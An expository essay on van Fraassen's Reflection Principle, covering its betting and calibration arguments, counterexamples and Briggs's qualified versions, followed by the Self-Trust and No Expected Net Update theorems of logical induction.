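# Logical inductors' trust in their future beliefs and van Fraassen's Reflection Principle

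## Van Fraassen's principle and the betting argument for it (1984)

According to the Reflection Principle, a proposed rule of rational belief, people should treat the opinions they may later come to hold as a guide to what to think now. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, put it forward in 1984 in the article *Belief and the Will*, and philosophers have argued over it since. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and co-authors proved a related mathematical result. They showed that a certain kind of algorithm, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes, comes to trust its own later probabilities in a limited sense.

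People postpone decisions until they know more, leave notes for themselves, and plan around what they expect to have learned by next week. In doing so, they trust their later judgment. Van Fraassen claimed that rationality requires this trust.

### Credence, supposition and expected value

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain thinks rain is likely but not certain. Bayesian philosophers model belief this way and hold that credences should obey the laws of probability. For example, a person's credences in rain and in no rain should add up to 1.

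A conditional credence is a credence in one claim on the supposition that another is true. The credence in rain given clouds is the credence in clouds and rain together divided by the credence in clouds. If those are 0.4 and 0.5, the conditional credence is 0.8. Under conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for learning, a person who learns only that there are clouds should change their credence in rain to 0.8, their earlier conditional credence.

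An expected value is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. A ticket that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads has an expected value of 50 cents, even though it never pays 50 cents.

### The principle and what follows from it

Write Cr_now(A) for a person's credence in some claim A today, and Cr_later(A) for their credence in it at a later time. Reflection is the requirement that

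Cr_now(A, given that Cr_later(A) = r) = r

for any value r that the person thinks possible. In plain words: a person's present credence in A, on the supposition that their later credence in A will be r, must itself be r. Someone who asks how likely a bridge is to be closed, supposing that by tomorrow they will be 80 percent sure of it, should answer 80 percent. They need not think that they will in fact be 80 percent sure tomorrow.

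Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, describes people who satisfy the principle as treating their future selves as experts. Spohn (2023) traces a cruder version to Robert Binkley, who argued in 1968 that if people now believe they will believe something tomorrow, they should believe it already. Spohn also mentions probabilistic principles nearly equivalent to van Fraassen's, from 1978 (Spohn's own) and 1983 (Michael Goldstein's). Van Fraassen set aside sentences that refer to the credence one has in them, such as "my later credence in this sentence will be below one half", but these matter a good deal for logical induction.

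Reflection has a consequence that is easier to picture than the principle itself. Suppose a person thinks that their credence in A tomorrow will be either 0.9 or 0.3, with even chances. By Reflection, their credence in A is 0.9 on one supposition and 0.3 on the other. The laws of probability then fix today's credence as the weighted average of the two:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

Present credence therefore equals expected later credence. A person whose credence today was 0.8 would expect, on average, to become less confident, and would have no good reason to wait before lowering their credence.

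The converse does not hold. The same person could have the same even chances of 0.9 and 0.3 tomorrow but regard tomorrow's opinion as worthless. Their credence in A would then stay at 0.6 whether they supposed that tomorrow's credence will be 0.9 or 0.3. Today's credence would still equal the average of the later ones, and the person would violate no law of probability, even though they do not trust their later self at all. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, admits that such an attitude is consistent, and asks what motive anyone would then have for forming the later opinion.

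The conditional and averaging requirements are easy to confuse because both are called Reflection. Huttegger (2013), in *In Defense of Reflection*, separates them and adds a still looser one, which requires only that present credence lie within the range of possible later credences. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, state the principle in its averaging form. Here "Reflection" always means the conditional formula of 1984. *Logical Induction* has separate theorems for the averaging and conditional properties of its algorithms.

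The averaging property holds automatically for anyone who is certain that they will conditionalize on one of several mutually exclusive findings. Their later credence will be one of their present conditional credences, and these average out to their present credence. But van Fraassen does not believe that rational people must always conditionalize, and Reflection appealed to him partly because it constrains people who change their minds in some other way.

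### Table Hands

The 1984 article's best-known argument for obeying the principle is based on betting. It assumes that a person with a credence of, for example, 0.3 in a claim regards 30 cents as a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. A Dutch strategy is a plan of bets made at different times that together guarantee the bettor a loss, even though each is fair by the bettor's credences when the bookmaker offers it. David Lewis had devised such a strategy against people who fail to conditionalize, and Huttegger points out that van Fraassen's argument has the same form.

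A bettor thinks today that there is a 0.4 chance that tomorrow, before the race, their credence in a win for the racehorse Table Hands will be 1/3. They also have a credence of 0.3 that tomorrow's credence will be 1/3 and the horse will lose, which leaves 0.1 that tomorrow's credence will be 1/3 and the horse will win. So their present credence in a win, given that tomorrow's will be 1/3, is 0.1 divided by 0.4, or 1/4, but Reflection requires it to be 1/3.

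A bookmaker who knows these numbers, and nothing special about the horse, sells the bettor three tickets today.

| Ticket | Pays | Fair price today |
|---|---|---|
| Loss ticket | $1 if tomorrow's credence in a win is 1/3 and the horse loses | $0.30 |
| Refund ticket | $3/4 if tomorrow's credence is anything else | 0.6 × 3/4 = $0.45 |
| Side ticket | $1/12 if tomorrow's credence is 1/3 | 0.4 × 1/12 = $1/30 |

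Together the tickets cost 3/4 + 1/30 of a dollar, a little over 78 cents. If the bettor's credence in a win tomorrow is anything other than 1/3, the refund ticket pays $3/4 and the others pay nothing. If it is 1/3, the side ticket pays $1/12 and the loss ticket becomes a plain bet against the horse. The bettor's credence in a loss is then 2/3, so they consider $2/3 a fair price for the loss ticket, and the bookmaker buys it back for that amount. Since 2/3 + 1/12 = 3/4, the bettor receives 75 cents in either case and has lost 1/30 of a dollar before the race starts.

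Together, the loss ticket and the refund ticket amount to a bet against Table Hands at a price of 3/4, with the money back if tomorrow's credence is not 1/3. The bet stands only if tomorrow's credence is 1/3, and the bettor then sells it for 2/3, losing 1/12. The side ticket spreads this loss evenly over all cases, which makes it smaller but certain.

In Briggs's general formula, the sum that changes hands is the chance of the later credence multiplied by the gap between that credence and the present conditional one. Here that is 0.4 × (1/3 − 1/4), which is 1/30 as before. If the gap runs the other way, the bookmaker takes the opposite side of each bet, so only a zero gap, which is what Reflection requires, prevents the bookmaker from profiting. The strategy needs the bettor to give the later credence some chance of coming about, and to have a definite credence in the claim when the time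 arrives.

Philosophers still dispute whether a sure loss of this kind shows that the bettor is irrational. By 1995 van Fraassen had stopped relying on the argument because he thought its model of decision might be too simple. He still used such bets, but only as an aid to thought.

### Calibration

His second argument relies on calibration instead of a bookmaker. A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match the frequencies, so that it rains on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast. If the bettor's later credences are well calibrated, then in a long run of races like that of Table Hands, the horse wins a third of the races in which the later credence in a win came to 1/3. The earlier conditional credence of 1/4 concerns the same races, which have only one frequency of wins, so the two figures cannot both be right. The bettor can see this today, so keeping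 the credence of 1/4 means expecting the later credences to be too high.

In 1995 van Fraassen illustrated this thought with weather forecasters. One of them announces a 50 percent chance of rain on the evening news and updates the figure overnight by the rules in a training manual. A reader of the manual discovers that the morning figure will be below 20 percent whatever data arrive overnight, so the reader can tell that something is wrong without waiting to see whether it rains. A cruder forecaster says "rain" when the probability is above 2/3 and "some chance of rain" when it is between 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose that on 100 days he says "rain" in the evening and "some chance of rain" the next morning. Either the evening or the morning announcements must be faulty. If it rained on 66 of those days or fewer, more than a third of the evening announcements were false. If it rained on 67 or more,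 the morning announcements understated the chance of rain.

From such cases van Fraassen drew what he called General Reflection, the looser requirement that present opinion lie within the range of the opinions one may come to hold. Applied to expected values of every kind, it implies the 1984 formula, though it sounds much weaker. The argument uses a contract that is void unless the later credence in A is r. If it is r, the holder gains 1 − r if A is true and loses r if A is false. At the later time, the contract is either void or a fair bet by the holder's own credence, so its expected value is zero in both cases. Today's expected value must therefore also be zero, which requires today's credence in A, given a later credence of r, to be exactly r. The derivation assumes that the holder will know their own credence at the later time. The person whose credence in A is 0.6 on either supposition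 fails this test, despite passing the averaging test for A.

The calibration argument seems sounder than the betting argument because it appeals to accuracy, not to a willingness to trade with anyone who asks. But it shows only that the earlier and later opinions cannot both be well calibrated, not that the earlier one is at fault. A forecaster with a faulty manual should repair the manual, and doing so may well leave the evening forecast unchanged.

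### Credence as commitment

Van Fraassen saw that neither argument would persuade anyone who already found the principle absurd, and he thought it does look unacceptable on one natural view of credences. On that view, a person who reports a credence of 0.7 is describing their own mind, much as a person who reports a pulse of 70 is describing their own body. Reflection would then link two psychological facts about the same person at different times. But people often have good evidence that their future state of mind will be a poor guide to the truth, and it is hard to see why they should ignore that evidence just because the mind is their own.

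His answer was to give up the view that credence reports are descriptions. On the position he called voluntarism, stating a credence means making a commitment, and the closest comparison is a promise. Someone who promises to return a book does more than report an intention. If they add that they will probably keep the book, the addition may be accurate, but it ruins the promise. Similarly, a person who violates Reflection goes on forming opinions while declining in advance to stand behind them.

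The 1995 article connects this to a puzzle named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, and I do not believe that it is" may well be true, but nobody can coherently assert it, because the speaker would express a belief in the first half and deny having it in the second. Van Fraassen finds the same two roles in the formula for Reflection, where Cr_now expresses an opinion and Cr_later, inside the supposition, states a fact about what someone will think. A purely descriptive account misses this kind of incoherence because the facts themselves do not contradict each other.

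Van Fraassen also gives an example of what the commitment requires of people. A scientist who rejects materialism discovers that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe in it, and that his own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. Van Fraassen thinks that the scientist, if asked whether he will become a materialist, should first respond by resolving to take care, now that he knows this, to change his mind only for good reasons. He may come to feel some sympathy for materialism without counting the feeling as his considered opinion.

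Van Fraassen left room for people to doubt themselves by distinguishing credence from objective chance, the probability that an event has regardless of what anyone thinks. A person can accept that there is a real chance that tomorrow's opinion will be mistaken, just as someone who makes a promise can admit that a certain share of such promises are not kept. These are statements about the world, including the speaker, and making them does not withdraw a commitment.

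The distinction probably helps less than it seems to. Beliefs about chances ordinarily guide credences. For example, a person who knows that a coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads, and knows nothing else that bears on the toss, should have a credence of 1/2 in heads. If the bettor learned that Table Hands has only a 1/4 chance of winning on the days when the bettor's own credence comes to 1/3, the sensible credence in a win, conditional on that later credence being 1/3, would be 1/4, but Reflection requires 1/3. The principle is compatible with doubting one's future credences when one doesn't know in which direction they will be wrong. It is a problem for people who do know, such as someone about to take a drug that will convince them they can fly, or someone who will have forgotten by next year what they are eating tonight.

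## Counterexamples and weaker principles (1991 to 2009)

In 1991 David Christensen described a drug, LSQ, that makes people believe to degree 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is certain today that they will have taken LSQ by tomorrow is also certain that their credence in being able to fly will then be 0.99, so Reflection requires them to have that credence today. But the drug's effect on their beliefs is no evidence that they can fly. Christensen wrote that satisfying Reflection in some cases would be "downright stupid", a line that van Fraassen quotes.

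Other philosophers soon added counterexamples, which Briggs sorts into six types. The types differ in what goes wrong with the later belief, so a revised principle that handles cases involving drugs may fail in cases of forgetting.

### How a later belief can mislead

William Talbott's example, also from 1991, involves only ordinary forgetting. A diner is eating spaghetti. By next year they will have forgotten this meal but will remember that they eat spaghetti on 10 percent of evenings, so their credence that they ate it tonight will reasonably be 0.10. Reflection requires them to adopt that credence now, while they are eating the spaghetti.

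Frank Arntzenius (2003) imagined monks who toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveler goes to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If the traveler goes by sea, the monks later replace their memories of the journey with memories of the mountains. A traveler on the mountain path can see where they are, but after arriving will have a credence of only 1/2 that they came that way, because they would have the same memories in either case. The mountain traveler's memories are true, and their later doubt is sensible.

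Maher's *Diachronic Rationality* (1992) describes a magician, Persi, who is so persuasive that anyone who talks to him becomes certain of what he says about a coin toss. Before talking to him, a listener is 90 percent sure that Persi knows the outcome. Reflection requires the listener to be certain of heads on the supposition that they will become certain of it. Maher puts the sensible credence on that supposition at 0.9. Briggs arrives at 0.95 by adding the 5 percent chance that Persi doesn't know but guesses correctly. The listener's later belief is good evidence, unlike the belief that LSQ produces, but it is weaker evidence than it will seem at the time.

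The other two cases are less clear. In Luc Bovens's example, a small-town scientist has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis but knows that most such scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, with good reason. In Briggs's own example, an agnostic is thinking of enrolling at a university where the professors hold that people may choose what to believe, and expects to leave believing in God.

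### Bets the bettor can see coming

If these people are right to violate Reflection, something must be wrong with the argument that a bookmaker can exploit them. Christensen answered that credences held at different times need not cohere. A person who changes their mind is no more inconsistent than two people who disagree, whom a bookmaker can exploit in the same way. Briggs replied that people could not draw inferences or make plans if their earlier and later beliefs were no more coherent with each other than the beliefs of strangers. This seems right about someone who adopts a bad policy for changing their beliefs, but it has less force against someone who only expects to have a drug forced on them.

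Maher, following Isaac Levi (1987), found a different fault. Suppose that a person is certain they cannot drive safely after ten drinks, and also certain that after ten drinks they will think they can. They give themselves an even chance of having ten drinks tonight. The bookmaker offers one bet now and another if they get drunk, with these results in units of value to the bettor:

| What happens | First bet | Second bet | Total |
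|---|---|---|---|
| The bettor stays sober | −1 | not offered | −1 |
| The bettor drinks and can drive safely | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| The bettor drinks and cannot drive safely | +2 | −3 | −1 |

Taken alone, the first bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the sober bettor, so it looks good. The drunk bettor, certain of being able to drive, will accept the second. But a sober bettor who knows that the second offer is coming will decline the first, because the two bets together lose one unit whatever happens. Maher compares the second offer to a tax on winnings, which makes a bet at even odds a bad one. If the bettor does not know whether the second offer will come, the loss is no longer certain, and risking a loss for a good enough prospect of gain is not irrational.

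Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, objected that this analysis assumes the bookmaker will go home after a refusal. Suppose the bookmaker comes back in the evening anyway. A drinker who has refused the first bet then has a 1/2 chance of getting drunk, taking the second bet by itself and, by their sober judgment, losing three units. The expected loss is 1.5 units, which is worse than the certain loss of one, so the drinker should accept the first bet while sober. In the Table Hands case, the expected loss from refusing is 1/30 of a dollar, the same as the certain loss from accepting.

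Skyrms proved his result for people who plan to update by some rule other than conditionalization, and did not extend it to Reflection. In his version too, refusing today's bets costs as much on average as accepting them. If the bookmaker pays a tiny premium on each trade, accepting the certain loss even looks better than refusing, because it involves more trades. The bookmaker also has a real incentive to come back, since one who starts with the bettor's credences and then conditionalizes will expect to make money by doing so.

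So foresight doesn't protect the bettor from a persistent bookmaker, and obeying Reflection doesn't either. A drinker who obeyed it by becoming convinced this afternoon that they could drive after ten drinks would still lose three units, because they would turn down the first bet but accept the second once drunk. The loss comes from the opinion they hold that evening, so adopting it earlier doesn't help. Skyrms denied that rationality always requires coherence. Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song will convince him it is safe to steer towards them, and Skyrms saw no reason for him to raise his present credence that it is safe just to make the later change count as conditionalization.

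Maher also used a betting example to argue against the principle. A person can bet on a coin toss, winning $1 if they are right and losing $2 if they are wrong. They can first take a free and harmless drug that is equally likely to make them certain of heads or certain of tails. If they obeyed Reflection, they would expect to win the bet they made after taking the drug, so the drug would be worth $1 to them. In fact they would be betting at random, with an expected loss of 50 cents. Talking to Persi also leads to a credence that the person does not now fully trust, but by Maher's figures it is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2, or 70 cents. Maher concluded that violating Reflection is not irrational in itself, but that it is usually irrational to bring about a change of opinion that one does not trust, unless the change has some other benefit, such as information that one cannot get in a better way.

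### Restricting the principle

A milder response keeps Reflection for people who have reason to trust themselves. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock (1994) imagined "Rational Joe", who sometimes misjudges his evidence but corrects the mistake as soon as he notices it, and expects to remain rational. Joe thinks he is as likely to overrate his evidence as to underrate it, so his expected errors cancel out and he satisfies Reflection. Briggs objects that few people are like Joe, and that the rest would be unwise to imitate him, much as ordinary people would be unwise to copy angels who never apologize. A person who suspects that someone will drug them has reason to violate Reflection even if no one does, and admitting that one is fallible does not seem wrong.

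Van Fraassen refused to restrict the principle. In his 1995 article on Ulysses, he defended it as General Reflection, which requires a person's present opinion to lie within the range of opinions they now think they may hold at a given later time. For credences, the range runs from the lowest to the highest value that the person thinks their later credence might take. The requirement also covers vague opinions, such as the opinion that rain is two to three times as likely as not, which puts the credence between 2/3 and 3/4.

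This form allows a wide range of current opinions to a person who foresees many possible later ones, but a person certain to take LSQ must now hold the only later opinion they foresee, 0.99. Van Fraassen's defense therefore depends on what counts as a later opinion.

Van Fraassen answers cases of forgetting by saying that a person's later opinion about the forgotten day should be vague. A year from now, the person should have a definite view of how often he used to eat croissants, but no view about whether he ate one on a particular morning. A completely vague opinion covers every number from 0 to 1, so it cannot conflict with what he believes today. But people who know only that something happened on 10 percent of days ordinarily have a credence of 0.10 that it happened on a given day, and it seems artificial to forbid this just to save the principle.

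Van Fraassen answered the drug and Siren cases with a dilemma. If people will still be in control of their opinions, integrity requires them to resolve now to change their minds only for good reasons. If they will not be in control, what they say later will not express an opinion, just as words spoken in sleep or dictated by a torturer do not. Reflection does not apply to times when a person will have no opinions, such as after death. Van Fraassen conceded that some cases fall on a continuum between these extremes, including confidence in one's driving after a good deal of wine. He dismissed Maher's ten drinks as a cartoonish fiction, partly because nobody can be sure how drink will affect them. He answered the example of the drug and the coin toss by saying that people who think a way of changing their minds will make them less accurate have already committed themselves not to use it.

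The dilemma handles LSQ better than Shangri-La, which appeared eight years later. The traveler who arrives there is in full control and has a genuine opinion. Resolving to change their mind only for good reasons wouldn't help, because on arrival they will have an excellent reason for doubt. Maher had already seen a general problem with such restrictions. Limiting the principle to changes with respectable causes, such as testimony, doesn't save it, because it still fails for Persi. Nobody can violate a principle limited to changes that the person regards as learning, because on Maher's account regarding a change as learning just is satisfying Reflection.

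Van Fraassen also argued that anyone who accepts conditionalization must accept General Reflection, because if a person conditionalizes, their present credence is an average of their possible later ones. According to Briggs, Jonathan Weisberg showed in 2007 that van Fraassen had confused the opinions a person might actually reach with those they think they might reach. For example, someone might be wrongly convinced that there is LSQ in their coffee. They will conditionalize perfectly well, but they expect to have a credence of 0.99 that they can fly, and their present credence is far lower. To obey Reflection, they would need to believe that they will conditionalize.

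### Qualified Reflection

Briggs builds that belief into the principle. Earlier philosophers had suggested informally that people should defer to their later selves only if they expect to receive true evidence and respond to it rationally, or if they trust their future memory and judgment. Qualified Reflection makes this exact. It keeps van Fraassen's formula but applies it only to a person who meets two conditions for every body of evidence B that they might acquire in the meantime:

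- They are certain that their later credence in A given B will equal their present credence in A given B.
- On the supposition that they will become certain of B, they are certain that B is true.

Briggs also assumes that the person knows their own present credences, will receive exactly one of the possible bodies of evidence, and can reasonably be certain that conditionalization is the right way to update.

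Given all this, the formula follows from the axioms of probability. Suppose that a doctor is waiting for a test with three possible results, and that A is the claim that a patient has a certain disease. The doctor's credences in the results are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and their credences in the disease given each result are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. If the doctor is certain to conditionalize on the true result, their later credence will be 0.9 in exactly the cases where one of the first two results is true. So to suppose that it will be 0.9 is to suppose that one of those results is true, and the present credence in the disease on that supposition is

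(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9) / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.9.

The same holds for any other numbers, because the calculation averages only results that lead to the same credence r. It does not depend on a bookmaker or on a promise to stand by one's later opinions.

The table shows how Briggs's conditions apply to the counterexamples.

| Case | Supposed later credence | Present credence on that supposition | Condition that fails |
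|---|---|---|---|
| LSQ | 0.99 | Near 0 | Conditionalizing or true evidence, depending on how the drug works |
| Spaghetti | 0.10 | Near 1 | Conditionalizing |
| Shangri-La | 1/2 | 1 | Conditionalizing |
| Persi | 1 | 0.95 | Conditionalizing |
| Small-town scientist | 0.01 | 0.01 | None |
| University | 0.90 | Depends on what the teaching does | Conditionalizing, unless the teaching only improves the student's use of evidence |

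The Shangri-La traveler's credence falls from 1, which conditionalizing can never bring about, so the traveler fails to conditionalize but is not unreasonable. The small-town scientist must obey Reflection, although Bovens meant the case to show that expecting evidence against a hypothesis is different from having it. If the scientist expects true evidence and a sound response to it, the poor record of similar discoveries already counts against the hypothesis. Briggs is probably right to accept this result, and allows that scientists may have practical reasons to be more confident than their evidence warrants.

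### Distorted Reflection

Hardly anyone is certain that they will always conditionalize on true evidence, and Qualified Reflection gives no advice to a person with even a slight doubt. Briggs therefore adds a second formula, Distorted Reflection:

Cr_now(A, given that Cr_later(A) = r) = r − D

Here D is the expected departure from good updating. For each body of evidence that might accompany a later credence of r, the departure is r minus the present credence in A given both that evidence and that later credence. D is the average of these departures, weighted by how likely each body of evidence is if the later credence is r. It is positive if the person expects r to be too high and negative if they expect it to be too low.

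In the Persi case, A is the claim that the coin landed heads, and r is 1. The listener will become certain of heads only if Persi reports heads. Such a report is 90 percent likely to come from knowledge and 5 percent likely to be a lucky guess, so the probability of heads given the report is 0.95. D is therefore 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and the present credence should be 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

Briggs also considers a version in which Persi talks faster when he is guessing, though the listener will believe him either way. A fast report of heads has probability 0.05 and supports heads to degree 0.5, while a slow one has probability 0.45 and supports heads to degree 1. D is then (0.5 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.45) / 0.5, which is again 0.05. The listener's answer is the same whether they expect a certain small error or an unlikely large one.

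In the LSQ case, if the drugged belief has no bearing on whether people can fly, D is 0.99 minus the present credence in flying. The formula then returns the present credence, so the person should ignore their future belief. If there is also a slim chance that they will get real evidence that they can fly, a later credence of 0.99 should carry some weight, but less the more likely they are to take the drug.

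Distorted Reflection is a theorem of probability, so it has no exceptions but also offers little guidance. D always equals r minus the conditional credence that the formula is meant to supply. Briggs compares it to Bayes's theorem, which helps by breaking a difficult quantity into easier parts. A person still has to work out how far to trust their later judgment. D can also be zero for someone who expects serious errors, as long as they think errors in both directions are equally likely. Briggs suggests that Rational Joe obeys Reflection through a lucky coincidence of this kind.

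### Incoherence and self-doubt

These principles explain when people should trust their later credences, but they don't explain the bookmaker's profit. Briggs's explanation starts from Moore's paradox. Nobody can coherently suppose that it is both raining and not raining, but anyone can suppose that it is raining and that they don't believe it. Similarly, holding contradictory beliefs is incoherent, but a person who suspects that they hold some may well be right. Briggs calls this suspicion self-doubt.

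The distinction yields a test for bets. A person is incoherent if a fixed set of bets, all fair by their actual credences, would lose in every possible situation, including situations in which the person would have had other credences. This happens to people who fail to conditionalize, provided that they cannot mistake their evidence, but not to people who violate Reflection. Suppose that the Table Hands bettor's credence tomorrow is something other than 1/3, so that the bookmaker never buys back the loss ticket. If that credence had been 1/3 and the horse had lost, the tickets, which cost about 78 cents, would have paid about $1.08. The bettor loses only because their actual credences rule out the situations in which the tickets would have paid off.

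A defender of the 1984 argument could reply that the bettor still loses the money, because they will never be in those other situations with those tickets. That is true, but it doesn't show that today's opinion is at fault. The drinker loses because of a later opinion that they are right to distrust. Van Fraassen, who rejects conditionalization as the standard of good updating, could also object that Briggs assumes it. The objection has some force, but LSQ and the ten drinks are bad ways to form beliefs by almost any standard.

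Two later writers also reject the betting argument. Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, counts a person as incoherent only if they would accept bets that lose money however one interprets the claims involved. By this test, the betting argument succeeds for the probability axioms but fails for Reflection, and Mahtani leaves open whether it succeeds for conditionalization. Michael Rescorla goes further in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), arguing that people who violate Reflection do not face a sure loss when the term is properly defined. He attributes the appearance of a sure loss to considering too narrow a set of gambling situations.

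The betting argument thus fails to show that everyone must obey Reflection. People who meet Briggs's conditions do not need the argument, because for them Reflection already follows from the axioms of probability. But those conditions concern people whose opinions change when they receive evidence, and Maher points out that people also learn by thinking. Someone who does not know the square root of 289 may expect that, if they work at it long enough, they will settle on the right number. They trust their later credence as Reflection requires, although they will receive no new evidence. Briggs's proof cannot account for this trust, because its axioms require a credence of 1 in every necessary truth, including those of arithmetic, so a person who obeyed them would already be certain of the answer.

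## What logical induction proved about future beliefs (2016)

Someone whose beliefs obey the laws of probability can't learn the square root of 289 by working it out, because they must already be at least as sure of the answer as they are that 1 + 1 = 2. The laws require them to be at least as sure of a claim as of anything that implies it, and 1 + 1 = 2 implies every truth of arithmetic.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that already follow from what one knows. *Logical Induction* illustrates it with a computer whose program one knows. A person may be unsure of the output because they have not seen the input, and then they need to look. If they have seen the input but have not had time to work out what the program does with it, their uncertainty is logical, and thinking is enough to resolve it.

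### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

In the model that Garrabrant and co-authors propose, a mechanical prover adds finitely many sentences to a list of theorems each day. For example, the list for day n might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The reasoner assigns probabilities to the sentences not yet on the list and revises those probabilities daily.

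As in the Table Hands bets, these probabilities serve as prices, here for shares that pay $1 if a sentence is true. Anyone may buy or sell at the day's price. A trader is a program that decides on each day n how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, in response to all the prices so far, including that day's. Two restrictions apply:

- The time that the program takes to produce its strategy for day n may grow only polynomially, which means no faster than some fixed power of n.
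- Its orders must vary continuously with the prices, so it cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling when a price crosses some line.

A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks 50 cents a day until the prover proves the sentence. After that, every share is worth a dollar, and the trader gains 50 cents a day at no further risk. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If the prover has shown that either A or B holds, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, then ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10, even if the prover never settles which one is true.

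A logical inductor is a computable sequence of daily prices that no such trader can exploit. This requirement, the logical induction criterion, weakens the older demand that no set of bets should guarantee the reasoner a loss. The older demand is too strict for a reasoner who needs time to work out what is provable, because a bookmaker who knows a theorem that the reasoner doesn't can guarantee them a loss. The criterion allows such losses and rules out only efficient strategies that make unlimited profits at limited risk. Garrabrant and co-authors construct an algorithm that meets the criterion, using a fixed-point theorem to find each day's prices.

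The criterion forces prices to become accurate before proofs are available. For example, a very slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no proof covers all inputs at once. The sentence "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down for any n, even if checking it would take centuries. If the prices of these sentences kept falling well short of $1, a trader could keep profiting by buying shares and waiting for the proofs. So the price of the nth sentence on day n must approach $1 as n grows. The same holds for every efficiently computable sequence of theorems, meaning a list whose nth member a program can write down in time polynomial in n. If the truth of the sentences looks random, prices approach the frequency with which they are true. The price of the claim that a very late digit of pi is a 7 approaches 10 cents, assuming that no efficient method predicts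 such digits.

### No Expected Net Update

A program computes the inductor's prices, so statements about those prices are mathematical, and the inductor assigns probabilities to them, including statements about its prices on later days. A deferral function f maps each day n to a later day f(n). The gap between n and f(n) can be a single day or can become enormous as n increases, provided that f(n) can be computed in time polynomial in f(n).

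Let A_n be the nth sentence in an efficiently computable sequence. Write Cr_now for the inductor's probabilities on day n, Cr_later for those on day f(n), and E_now for an expected value on day n. The inductor's prices determine the expected values as well. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, E_now(X) is the average of the day's prices for the n sentences "X is above 0", "X is above 1/n", "X is above 2/n" and so on. Theorem 4.12.2, called No Expected Net Update, is

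Cr_now(A_n) ≈ E_now(Cr_later(A_n))

where ≈ means that the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. In words: in the long run, the present probability of a sentence equals the probability that the inductor now expects it to have later. This is the averaging property that follows from Reflection. Theorem 4.12.1 extends it from sentences to any quantity between 0 and 1 that the axioms pin down, such as the output of a program.

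A reasoner can satisfy averaging without trusting its future beliefs, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) show with an extreme case in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. In their example, a reasoner has a credence of 0.5 in A. It is certain that by a given later day it will have worked out whether A is true, but will react insanely, with a credence of 0 if A is true and 1 if A is false. Its expected later credence is 0.5, as averaging requires. But on the supposition that it will become certain of A, it should now be certain that A is false.

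### Self-Trust

A better expression of trust would be that the present probability of A_n, given that its later probability will be above some threshold p, is at least p. Theorem 4.12.4, the Self-Trust theorem, comes close to this but differs in two ways. It multiplies both sides by the probability of the condition, so that nobody has to divide by zero. It also replaces the condition with a continuous indicator, a weight W that depends on the later probability. W is 0 if the later probability is p or less, climbs in a straight line as that probability rises from p to p + δ, and is 1 from there on. The width δ can be any positive number and may vary from day to day. The theorem is

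E_now(1_A × W) ≳ p × E_now(W)

where 1_A is 1 if A_n is true and 0 if it is false. The sign ≳ means that the left side may fall short of the right only by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows. In words: given that a sentence will later have a probability above p, its present probability is at least p, apart from a vanishing error. If p is 0.95, this holds even for sentences that the inductor currently rates as unlikely.

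Suppose the threshold is 0.7, the width is 0.1, and the later probability of A is equally likely to be 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. Suppose also that the inductor's present probability of A, conditional on each of these values, equals that value.

| Later probability of A | Weight W | Present probability of A in that case | Weight × present probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
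| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The left side of the theorem is the average of the last column, 0.425. The right side is 0.7 times the average weight of 0.5, which is 0.35, so the inequality holds. Dividing both sides by 0.5 converts the inequality back to conditional probabilities. Given a later probability above about 0.7, the present probability of A is 0.85, which is more than 0.7.

The insane reasoner fails this test. Its later credence is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average weight is again 0.5 and the right side is 0.35. But A is false whenever the weight is 1, so the left side is 0.

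Testing only one threshold can miss a milder failure. Someone who had the three later credences in the table but thought them worthless would give A the same credence, about 0.717 (their average), conditional on any of them. At a threshold of 0.7 they would pass, with 0.358 against the required 0.35. At a threshold of 0.8 only the later credence of 0.9 would count, and they would fail, with 0.239 against the required 0.267. The theorem covers every threshold, so a logical inductor cannot indefinitely treat its later probabilities as worthless even in this milder way.

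### Why the theorem holds

The proof starts on day f(n). The "later" probability of A_n is by then the current one, and another theorem in the paper shows that a logical inductor's expectations about its own current probabilities become accurate in the long run. On day f(n), then, W is in effect a known number, and the expected value of 1_A × W is close to the probability of A_n multiplied by W. If W is above 0, that probability is above p. If W is 0, both sides of the inequality are 0. Either way, with E_later for expected values on day f(n),

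E_later(1_A × W) ≳ p × E_later(W).

The remaining step uses a property called preemptive learning to carry the inequality back to day n. If the inductor's prices will always come to fit some efficiently computable pattern later, then in the limit of large n they already fit it on day n.

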